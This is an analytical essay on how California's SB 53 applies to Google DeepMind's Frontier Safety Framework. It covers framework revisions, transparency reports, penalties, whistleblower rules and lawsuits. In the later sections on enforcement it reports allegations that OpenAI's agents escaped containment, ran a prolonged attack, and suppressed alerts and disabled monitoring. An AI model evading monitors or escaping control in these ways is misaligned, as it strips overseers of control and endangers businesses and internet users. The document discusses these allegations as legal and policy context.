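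The first change in the table matters most. In version 3.0, Google explained that it reassessed improved models because an improvement might undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 requires another full assessment only if Google believes this could happen. Version 3.0 already gave Google some leeway, since it could skip steps where an earlier assessment was "still appropriate". It also stopped requiring reassessments once Google had deployed a more capable model, a limit that version 3.1 drops. Even so, Google now has more discretion over whether to fully assess an improved model.

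### A study of changes that companies don't announce

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a September study from the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that companies often describe revisions to their safety frameworks incompletely. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks of twelve AI developers and traced 710 commitments across twelve revisions. Commitments ranged from firm promises to statements that the company "may" do something.

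Zhu classified each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document or new. A change was material if it altered, for example, who had to act, what triggered the action or how strongly the company had committed itself. Zhu checked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of each material change. Zhu classified a change as partly announced if the account identified the commitment or its general subject but not how the commitment had changed, and as silent if the account didn't identify even the subject.

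The companies had published some account of eight of the twelve revisions. Two of those eight were Google's:

| | Google, 2.0 to 3.0 | Google, 3.0 to 3.1 | All eight revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material changes | 32 | 27 | 392 |
| Fully announced | 8 | 14 | 140 |
| Partly announced | 11 | 10 | 134 |
| Silent | 13 | 3 | 118 |
| Weakened, removed or moved | 17 | 6 | 187 |
| Strengthened | 7 | 10 | 54 |
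| Added | 8 | 11 | 151 |

Google fully announced 52% of the changes in version 3.1, the highest share for any of the eight revisions. Version 3.1 was also one of the few revisions that strengthened more existing commitments than it weakened. The previous revision, version 3.0, was much worse. For example, Google had defined a threshold for AI research partly by a doubling in the speed of progress, but it dropped that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. It also replaced three named councils with "the appropriate governance function", an unnamed body that still approves some of its releases.

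In version 3.1, Google fully announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened commitments but none of the six that weakened them. Zhu's article doesn't quote those six, so they may not be the same as the changes in the comparison above. Google left only three changes of any kind unannounced, so it must have partly announced at least three of the six.

Zhu found a similar pattern across the industry. Companies did not fully announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. The gap was much smaller for changes made silently, at 33% and 30%. Companies usually gave some hint that a weakened commitment had changed, but were less likely to make clear that it had become weaker.

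An important limitation of this finding is that Zhu was the only human coder, and Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks. The models disagreed with Zhu most often about whether a change was fully or partly announced, and the 70% and 52% figures depend on that distinction. Google's six weakened commitments are also too few to show a habit. Zhu does not claim that companies hide changes on purpose. The people who write a changelog may simply remember the improvements they worked on.

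### Do Google's reasons amount to a justification?

Google published version 3.1 and its explanations on the same day, so it met the 30-day deadline. It is less clear whether the explanations count as a "justification", a term SB 53 also leaves undefined.

Google gives brief reasons for its two largest additions, TCLs and Security Level 2+. The statute sets no minimum length for these reasons. Google also writes "We've also provided more detail" without explaining why, though few readers would expect a reason for adding a glossary.

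Google gives no reason for loosening the rule on reassessing updated models. Whether that breaches SB 53 depends on how much of a revision the company has to justify. The statute refers to "a justification for that modification", in the singular. Google could argue that it made one modification, version 3.1, and explained its main purpose. On a stricter reading, the justification has to cover every material part of the revision, because otherwise a company could weaken an important commitment and explain only a popular improvement made at the same time.

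The stricter reading fits the rule's purpose better, because companies usually explain improvements voluntarily, and a duty to justify changes is most useful when a company weakens something. But the text doesn't clearly require a separate reason for each change, and a court might well accept Google's explanation of the revision as a whole. Google is therefore probably safe, but its silence on reassessment leaves it open to a reasonable challenge.

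Google could also have made its reasons easier to find. SB 53 requires a company to publish the justification "clearly and conspicuously", along with the modified framework. Google put its reasons near the end of a twenty-page PDF and in the lower half of a blog post about the previous version.

Zhu thinks the law requires the wrong thing. A justification explains why a framework changed, but a reader also needs to know exactly what changed. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and its direction. A redline (a copy that marks every edit) would also satisfy the proposal. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

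A redline can bury one important change among dozens of trivial ones, but it would take Google almost no effort to produce. Anyone can already make one from the old versions on Google's website, so Google isn't concealing its changes. However, few customers or journalists will compare two long PDFs line by line.

### When is a model "substantially modified"?

Google has to publish a transparency report for a new frontier model and for a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. SB 53 doesn't define that phrase, but Element 6 requires each company to describe how it decides when a model has been modified enough to require a report.

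Google DeepMind treats two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A model from a new foundational run is new, regardless of its name. A later version of an existing model meets Google's test if it has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and if Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its case for accepting the model's risks.

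Google checks the first part with a material capability change assessment. After a round of further training, staff look at the new version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. They compare it with the last version that went through a full critical capability assessment. This is a good baseline because small improvements can add up to a large one. For the second part, Google "may" run lighter versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

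Suppose Google has fully assessed a flagship model and found it below every capability level. On invented scales, the model scored 70 in programming and 40 in hacking, where the alert threshold is 60. Google then prepares four updates:

| Update | Material increase in capability? | Could it undermine the case for accepting the risk? | Substantial modification under the FSF? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and faster; programming 71, hacking 40 | No | No | No |
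| Programming 85, hacking 62 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Programming 85, hacking 41 | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Same abilities, but no longer refuses hacking requests | No | Debatable | No |

The first two cases are easy. In the third, customers get a model that is much better at programming, which most people would call a substantial modification. Google could still decide that the update needs neither a full assessment nor a new report. Under version 3.0, the improvement in programming alone would have called for a further assessment.

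The fourth update changes how people can use the model without making it more capable. Google could reasonably argue that this is not a substantial modification, because its original assessment found the risk acceptable even without safeguards. But a model that starts helping with hacking is a very different product, and California might consider it substantially modified.

Google's test suits decisions about whether to reassess a model's risks, but it works poorly for deciding whether to publish a new transparency report. Those reports also include ordinary facts, such as a model's intended uses and the forms of output it supports. If Google added video output to a model, the old report would be out of date even if the model were no more dangerous. In the FSF, Google also connects "substantial modification" only to another capability assessment, never to a public report, so its answer to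 this part of element 6 is incomplete.

This has made little difference so far, because Google often publishes a card even when its own test would not require one. For example, it published a card for Gemini 3.8 Flash although it had found no material increase in the FSF's domains since the previous version.

### What a transparency report contains

Every frontier developer's report must include the company's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, forms of output, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

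Companies can put all of this in a model card, a standard document about a model's design and performance. Google was already expanding its cards before the law took effect. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind said it was giving more information than before about training data, distribution and intended uses.

The Gemini 3.7 Flash card of August 2026 is a useful one to check because it includes a result for every level in version 3.1. The model belongs to Google's smaller Flash line, so it may fall below SB 53's compute threshold, in which case Google published the card by choice. If the law does apply, the items that call for the most judgement compare as follows:

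| Item in the statute | What Google provides | Does it satisfy the item? |
|---|---|---|
| Intended uses | Agentic workflows, complex video reasoning, coding and enterprise workflows | Yes |
| General restrictions on use | A reference to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card | Doubtful |
| Risk assessments and their results | A finding for every CCL and TCL, with reasons for some | Yes |
| Other steps under the framework | Stronger safeguards after the model crossed two alert thresholds | Probably |

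Google DeepMind describes experts' attempts to get the model's help with two attack scenarios. This would cover the item on outside evaluators only if readers could tell whether the experts worked for Google. Most of the remaining items, such as the release date and languages, are facts that Google can state in a line each.

The 3.7 Flash card relies on the 3.6 Flash card for its restrictions on use, which is a weakness. SB 53 requires a report "containing" those restrictions, which suggests that a reference to another card is not enough. Google could reply that a reader needs only one more click, but it also says that it may update its cards. A change to the 3.6 Flash card could therefore alter the stated restrictions on 3.7 Flash without any change to the 3.7 Flash card.

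Google still publishes more about some models than the law requires. SB 53 calls for summaries, while Google published separate safety reports on Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. The statute encourages such extra disclosures but leaves them optional.

### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and called it its most capable model yet, but published no model card with it. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing. Critics said this broke promises Google had made at a White House meeting in July 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Those promises were voluntary, so Google faced no legal deadline for publishing the card.

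An AI governance expert called the card Google eventually published "meager", according to Fortune. A Google spokesperson said the company would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". The expert worried that Google might then stop releasing separate results for versions adapted for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

A delay like this would breach SB 53 if the model was a frontier model, because the law requires Google to publish the report by the time it releases the model. Publishing a card later would not undo the breach. Google could still publish a fuller report once per model family, but it would also have to publish the shorter report for each new or substantially modified frontier model.

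Google could not avoid SB 53's disclosure requirements by calling a release a preview. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, said that Google planned to publish the next detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro, which a footnote describes as "experimental". SB 53 has no general exception for previews or experiments, and the law's exemption for outside testing would be hard to claim for a model that the public could use for everyday work.

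A company could still avoid publishing by deciding that its model isn't covered. Fortune reported that OpenAI issued no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. SB 53 replaces that kind of judgement with a compute threshold, though outsiders can't easily check whether a model meets it.

It is also difficult to check whether Google now publishes its cards on time, because its list gives the date of each card's latest update, not its first publication. The Gemini 4 Argon card, for example, is dated 13 October, about two weeks after Google announced the model. Google was late if the first trusted cyber defenders were already using Argon for real work and no earlier card existed, but it may have met the deadline if it was revising an existing card that day. Google could settle such questions by also listing each card's first publication date.

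### Summaries that the public does not see

Google must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months unless it gives the office another reasonable schedule in writing. Google has not said publicly which schedule it uses.

The office must set up a way for companies to submit these assessments, according to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025). The public doesn't receive them. California's constitution requires lawmakers to justify any limit on access to officials' writings, and SB 53 includes findings to do so, according to the legislative digest reproduced by the bill tracker Plural Policy (2025).

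Google has good reasons for confidentiality. A detailed summary could reveal its research plans to competitors, or show an attacker which safeguards to avoid. Charnock and colleagues add that news of a company shifting computing power to internal AI research might push its rivals to do the same. They suggest that companies publish general summaries and give regulators the sensitive details privately.

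Because the office receives its summaries in private, Google has less reason to leave things out. But SB 53 doesn't specify what a summary must contain. A company could send a page of reassurance or a detailed account of what its models do. Charnock and colleagues propose questions that would make the summaries more useful, including:

- how long models work without human direction, from seconds to days;
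- which tasks they perform, and which uses the company prohibits;
- how much of the company's internal computing they use;
- whether staff have tried to make the models fool their monitors;
- roughly how many employees have access, and how senior they are.

The answers would help the office notice trends. If a company's models worked alone for ten minutes in one quarter and, a year later, for two days, the state would know that human oversight had become much less frequent, even if nothing had gone wrong.

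The words "any assessment" also leave a gap, because a company that does no assessments has nothing to summarise. Google commits to periodic assessments of misalignment risk only once a model reaches the Stealth TCL, which Gemini 3.7 Flash had not, and the FSF does not define "periodic".

Google may assess internal risks more often than it promises to. An outside study such as METR's might also count, since the provision doesn't specify who must make the assessment. But the public can't tell whether Google's summaries cover such work, or how much the office has learned from them.

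## What happens if Google makes a false statement or breaks its own framework?

Only California's Attorney General can sue Google for penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation, a tiny amount for a company of Google's size. Google probably faces a larger legal risk from the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), an older and broader California statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Google and four other AI companies under the UCL. Four days later, the state sued OpenAI under the same law.

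### Five kinds of violation

SB 53's penalty section, 22757.15, covers four kinds of failure, including false statements. The law has two separate rules on false statements, so Google can incur a penalty in five ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Violation | Example | Good-faith defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to publish or send a compliant document | Google releases a new frontier model without a transparency report | No |
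| Failing to report a critical safety incident | Google waits two months to report a theft of weights that led to a death | No |
| Failing to comply with its own framework | Google releases a model that it knows has reached the CBRN CCL, without a safety case | No |
| Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk | Google claims that a model can't help anyone make a nerve agent, although its tests showed the opposite | Yes |
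| Making a materially false or misleading statement about implementing or complying with its framework | Google claims to have approved a safety case that nobody wrote | Yes |

The good-faith defence covers only statements. If Google released a dangerous model without the safety case that the FSF requires, it could not escape liability by showing that it had acted in good faith. A court might still set a low penalty, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation.

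One decision can lead to several violations. If Google skipped the safety case and then wrote in the model card that it had followed the FSF, it would have broken its framework and made a false statement about complying with it. The card might also fail as a transparency report, which has to summarise the steps Google took under its framework.

The penalty section does not cover all of the act's duties. For example, SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework, but the section does not list skipping it as a violation. Google has largely closed this gap by promising a yearly review in the FSF, since a company can be penalized for failing to comply with its own framework. The section also leaves out the whistleblower rules, which are in the Labor Code and which employees can enforce in court themselves.

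### When is a statement "materially" false or misleading?

SB 53 doesn't define "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if a reasonable person would consider it important when making a decision. Here, that person might be a hospital manager choosing an AI supplier or an official deciding whether to investigate. It would matter a great deal to either of them if Google wrote that a model was below the CBRN CCL when its own tests had put the model above it, but hardly at all if Google wrote that twelve experts had tested a model when only eleven had.

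Google could also mislead people with a true statement. For example, it might report that outside testers "found no way around the safeguards" but leave out that they had only one afternoon to try. The false-statement rules don't penalise leaving something out on its own, but an omission can make a statement misleading.

The two rules in the California Legislature's text cover different subjects. The rule on risk covers statements about catastrophic risk from a company's frontier models and how the company manages that risk. "Catastrophic risk" and "frontier model" are narrowly defined, so the rule would not cover a false claim about a small Gemini model trained below the compute threshold, and it usually would not cover one about the danger of mass manipulation.

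The rule on the framework doesn't mention any particular kind of model or risk. If Google falsely claimed to have tested that small model as the FSF requires, the Attorney General could argue that this rule applied even though the rule on risk did not. Google could reply that its statutory framework includes only the FSF's passages on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

Both rules also apply to statements outside official documents such as model cards, including those in a blog post, an interview or a reply to a journalist. A Google spokesperson could therefore expose the company to a penalty by making a false statement that no safety researcher had checked.

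Google's finding that a model has not reached a CCL is harder to challenge than a purely factual statement because it is partly a judgement. The Attorney General would probably need internal evidence, such as messages showing that the testers had reached a different conclusion or that Google had no basis for its claim.

### The defence for honest mistakes

The false-statement rules do not apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". If an executive ignores an obvious warning that a test result is false and then sincerely repeats it, the statement is made in good faith but is not reasonable. An executive who knows that the result is wrong has not acted in good faith, even if the paperwork looks convincing.

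SB 53 does not specify who has to prove good faith. A party that relies on an exception usually has to prove that it applies, which would put the burden on Google. That would be sensible, because Google would hold most of the evidence about what its staff knew.

Three imagined statements show how the rules would work in practice.

Suppose Google writes in a model card, "An outside laboratory spent six weeks attacking our safeguards against biological weapons and found no universal jailbreak," when the laboratory actually had four days and found two jailbreaks that worked on almost any request. The contract and the laboratory's report would prove the statement false, and most people would consider the difference important. If whoever wrote the statement had seen the report, the good-faith defence would fail. Google would probably not have broken the FSF, which doesn't require outside testing,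 so it would be liable only for the false statement.

Suppose Google writes in a transparency report, "We involved outside experts in assessing the model as appropriate," when it consulted nobody because managers thought their own staff knew enough. As a promise in the FSF about future models, this would be very hard to break. It is riskier as a report on a finished assessment, because most readers would conclude that at least one outsider had taken part. Google could answer that "as appropriate" allowed for involving nobody, but that answer would be weak because a transparency report has to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

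Suppose Google makes an honest mistake. It writes, "We ran our full assessment, and the model did not reach the cyber CCL," then discovers that a software fault had stopped the model from using its tools in a third of the tests. Without the fault, the model reaches the CCL. The original statement was probably reasonable if Google had made the usual checks, but probably not if an engineer had pointed out the strange results before the release and nobody had looked into them.

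Google could not rely on the defence if it repeated the claim after finding the fault. It is less certain whether Google would lose the defence by leaving the old card online, since SB 53 does not expressly require it to correct a statement. Google would also have released a model at a CCL without a safety case. It could argue that it still complied with the FSF, because the framework's rules for accepting risk depend on what the assessment indicated at the time.

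### Why vague promises are harder to break

A vague framework is harder to break than a specific one. If a company promises that two outside teams will each have three weeks to test every new flagship model, and then gives one team 19 days, it has broken its framework. A company that promises to involve outsiders "where appropriate" and involves none probably has not broken its own, although its model received far less scrutiny.

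A court would presumably set a small penalty for the missing two days, but the company's lawyers might advise it to delete the number from the next version. The duty to comply with a framework therefore discourages the kind of promise most useful to the public, one that outsiders can check.

Words such as "as appropriate" still constrain a company, because they imply that somebody will make a judgement. If Google's safety staff concluded that they needed outside help with a model, and a manager refused only to save money, the Attorney General could argue that Google had failed to meet its own standard of what was appropriate. Proving this would require internal messages or a witness, whereas dates alone would be enough to prove that Google had broken a three-week commitment.

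The duty to describe pushes in the other direction. A framework has to describe "how" the company approaches each of the ten elements, and a sufficiently vague passage does not do this. A company might write any of the following about incidents:

- "We take incidents seriously and respond appropriately."
- "A security team reviews alerts day and night. It refers serious ones to a committee, which decides whether to inform the state."
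- "The committee meets within four hours of a serious alert."

The first version could well fail the duty because readers learn nothing from it about how the company handles incidents. The second describes an approach without committing the company to a number or a deadline. The third adds a promise that the company could break by being late to a meeting. A company can write something informative without much legal risk by naming the people involved and the steps they take.

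The act partly supports a strict reading of the duty. In a closing section that AGORA reproduces, the Legislature directed that the act "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes", which include creating more transparency. But lawmakers set no standard for how detailed a description must be, so a court might hesitate to penalise a company for vagueness.

Google's hedged wording makes it harder to prove that the company broke its framework. But if the strict reading is right, it also makes it easier to argue that Google never published a compliant one. An inadequate description is also easier to detect than a broken promise, because the Attorney General can read the framework on Google's website without a witness or a subpoena, while a broken promise usually happens inside the company, where few people can see it.

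### A maximum of $1 million per violation

As enacted, SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity. Some summaries wrongly include a higher maximum for repeat violations, which may be because an earlier version of the bill had a top penalty of $10 million.

Alphabet's revenue was roughly $400 billion in 2025, or about $1 million every 80 seconds. If releasing a model two weeks early were worth $50 million to Google, a single $1 million penalty would do little to discourage it from skipping a test, even if the state were certain to find out.

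The number of violations therefore matters more than the cap, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. Imagine that Google released a model without the full assessment that the FSF requires, and falsely claimed in a model card, a blog post and an interview that it had done one. The model then stayed on the market for 240 days. A court could count the violations in several ways:

| Method of counting | Violations | Maximum penalty |
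|---|---|---|
| One broken promise and one false claim | 2 | $2 million |
| One broken promise and three false statements | 4 | $4 million |
| One broken promise for each day on the market, and three false statements | 243 | $243 million |

The third method is the hardest to defend because legislatures often specify that each day counts as a separate violation when they want that result, and California's did not here. Even $243 million would be about 0.06% of Alphabet's yearly revenue.

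Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so customers, rivals, victims of an attack and local prosecutors have no way to seek it themselves. A developer's risk of being penalized therefore depends heavily on one elected official's priorities and staffing.

The penalty section also provides only for money and does not mention orders requiring a company to run a missing test, correct a false statement or withdraw a model. However, the Legislature left remedies under other laws in place, so the Attorney General could seek such an order under the UCL. A finding that Google had lied about safety could also cost it more in lost customers and government contracts than the penalty would.

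### How a breach would come to light

Google's own safety staff are the people most likely to notice if it breaks its framework. SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that Google's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that Google has violated the act, Google may not prevent them from reporting this to the Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, or punish them for doing so.

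An employee who reports a broken framework promise does not have to show that anyone is in danger, because the broken promise is itself a violation. Vague wording weakens this protection in practice, because an engineer can tell much more easily whether Google skipped a promised test than whether it failed to do something "appropriate".

The protections cover risks from all of a frontier developer's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. An engineer who finds a catastrophic risk in a small Gemini model can therefore report it without first working out how much compute was used to train the model.

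Google must tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally. It must send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

If Google demoted an engineer two weeks after she contacted the Attorney General, she would first have to show that her report had probably contributed to the demotion. Google would then need "clear and convincing evidence", a high standard, that it would have demoted her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge could block the demotion while the case continued, and Google might have to pay her lawyers' fees if she won.

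The act's whistleblower protections don't cover disclosures to journalists, so an employee who leaks a test result to a newspaper can't rely on them. They also don't cover a software engineer with no safety responsibilities, although California's general whistleblower law may protect reports that the company has broken the law. It is uncertain whether a researcher at Google DeepMind's London headquarters could use the new protections, because California's labour laws mainly protect people who work in the state.

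Outside researchers and journalists can compare the FSF with Google's model cards and look for missing reports or contradictions, as a Fortune reporter did with the late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They can also test a public model to see whether its safeguards work as Google claims. Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. Outsiders can also send evidence to the Attorney General.

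These methods work best for documents and public products. An outsider might notice that a transparency report was missing on release day, but could not tell that Google had ignored a warning from its own testers. Google's confidential summaries for the state would not help outsiders either.

**The Attorney General.** SB 53 gives the Attorney General no new right to inspect a company, but the office can use its general investigative powers. Around the start of October 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that the department was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws, which could include SB 53. In September, Bonta had said his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns, according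 to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Neither account mentions Google.

The OpenAI investigation shows the value and limits of these powers. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's Office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more than it had disclosed publicly. But the state complains that OpenAI otherwise sent mostly public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. If Google resisted similarly, the state might have to sue before it knew whether Google had kept its promises.

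### California's case against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its title page cites the UCL and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

The conduct alleged in the state's deception claim against OpenAI closely resembles two violations of SB 53, which are making a misleading statement about managing catastrophic risk and failing to follow a framework. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in environments secure enough to contain them. But according to the California Attorney General, OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, and it "failed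 to comply with its own internal policies".

SB 53 could also play a part in a UCL case. The UCL covers "unlawful" practices, so a plaintiff can use it to challenge a violation of another statute. It also covers "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, which don't have to violate any other law. This gives the state several advantages over suing under SB 53 alone:

- It would not have to prove that a model's training used more than 10^26 operations.
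- It could challenge misleading claims about harms far smaller than SB 53's catastrophic risks.
- It could rely on statements outside the company's statutory framework.
- It could ask a judge to order changes to the company's practices.
- It would not face SB 53's good-faith defence, which applies only to that act's own rules on statements.

The penalties are smaller than SB 53's but may be easier to multiply. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation. But if a court counted every person who received a misleading assurance as a separate violation, the maximum for a million recipients could be $2.5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through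 unfair competition and give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

The case matters to Google because the FSF confidently describes Google's practices in addition to making cautious promises. It calls Google's governance "well-established and comprehensive" and its security protections "state-of-the-art". Neither phrase commits Google to a particular action, so neither is a promise Google could easily break. But if California persuades a court that OpenAI's general assurances were deceptive, a plaintiff could make the same argument about Google's.

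Google would have a reasonable defence, because courts often treat vague praise as ordinary advertising that no sensible person would rely on. That defence might cover "state-of-the-art", but not a specific claim that staff monitor every test. It is also weaker for a safety framework than for an advertisement, because officials and customers read a framework to find out what the company does.

A victory for the state would also reduce the benefit of keeping a separate, voluntary safety policy. If a company broke a promise it had published only in that policy, the state could argue under the UCL that the company had misled the public. Google could face the same argument over statements in its blog posts and model cards.

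The nuisance claim depends much less on what a company has promised. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing endangered businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this danger outweighed the social value of the tests. On that theory, Google could be liable for a dangerous test that fully complied with the FSF. SB 53 would not protect Google, because the Legislature specified that the act does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws.

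The accusations against OpenAI go beyond anything publicly known about Google. California describes a two-and-a-half-day attack by hundreds of agents, which is far more serious than what Google and Irregular have reported about Gemini's break-ins in May. NPR reports that the state has also accused OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. However, OpenAI's defence that its competitors have the same problem could draw attention to Google.

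### The nonprofits' case against Google and four rivals

The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Google and other AI companies on 12 November. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Google LLC, Anthropic, Meta, and companies belonging to OpenAI and SpaceX as defendants. It doesn't name Alphabet or Google DeepMind, but this doesn't settle which company would owe Google's duties under SB 53.

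The nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. They accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* also says the case includes public nuisance and relies on past incidents and possible future harm.

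The nonprofits can't collect SB 53's penalty, but a private plaintiff may still be able to use a violation of the act to support a request for a court order under the UCL. A private plaintiff has to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. Google may well dispute that they had to, since a group that campaigns on technology arguably chose to work on those dangers.

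The evidence against Google in the opening pages is thin. The complaint begins with OpenAI's July attack, then gives four more examples of AI agents acting without human control. News reports cited in its footnotes link all four to OpenAI or Anthropic. For Google, the introduction cites a Google DeepMind paper. According to the paper, AI matching or exceeding human intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2030 and cause harms that "permanently destroy humanity".

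The plaintiffs are using a company's honest warning as evidence against it. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), California did something similar when it cited OpenAI's report that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If courts give such disclosures great weight, companies may become less willing to publish bad news. SB 53 limits how much Google could withhold, because Google's transparency reports must still cover catastrophic risk.

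The FSF would be an obvious part of Google's defence. The nonprofits allege that the companies "have no realistic plan" to prevent further harm, and Google could respond by pointing to the framework's capability levels, safeguards and release reviews. To be persuasive, Google would have to present the FSF as a firm set of rules that its staff follow. In a dispute over whether it had broken the framework, it would benefit from presenting the FSF as flexible, and opposing lawyers would notice the difference.

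The lawsuit could also reveal how Google applies the FSF. If the case survives Google's early objections, the nonprofits could demand relevant internal documents, perhaps including safety cases and records of disputed releases. Those documents might support Google's account or give the Attorney General evidence for a case under SB 53.

A complete halt to new models seems unlikely, because a state judge would have to stop the central work of five companies based largely on harm that has not yet happened. A narrower order is more plausible. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and Hindustan Times reported in November that the request was still pending. If a California court imposed a similar condition on Google, the company would need outside oversight to develop new models, even though the Legislature removed mandatory audits from SB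 53.
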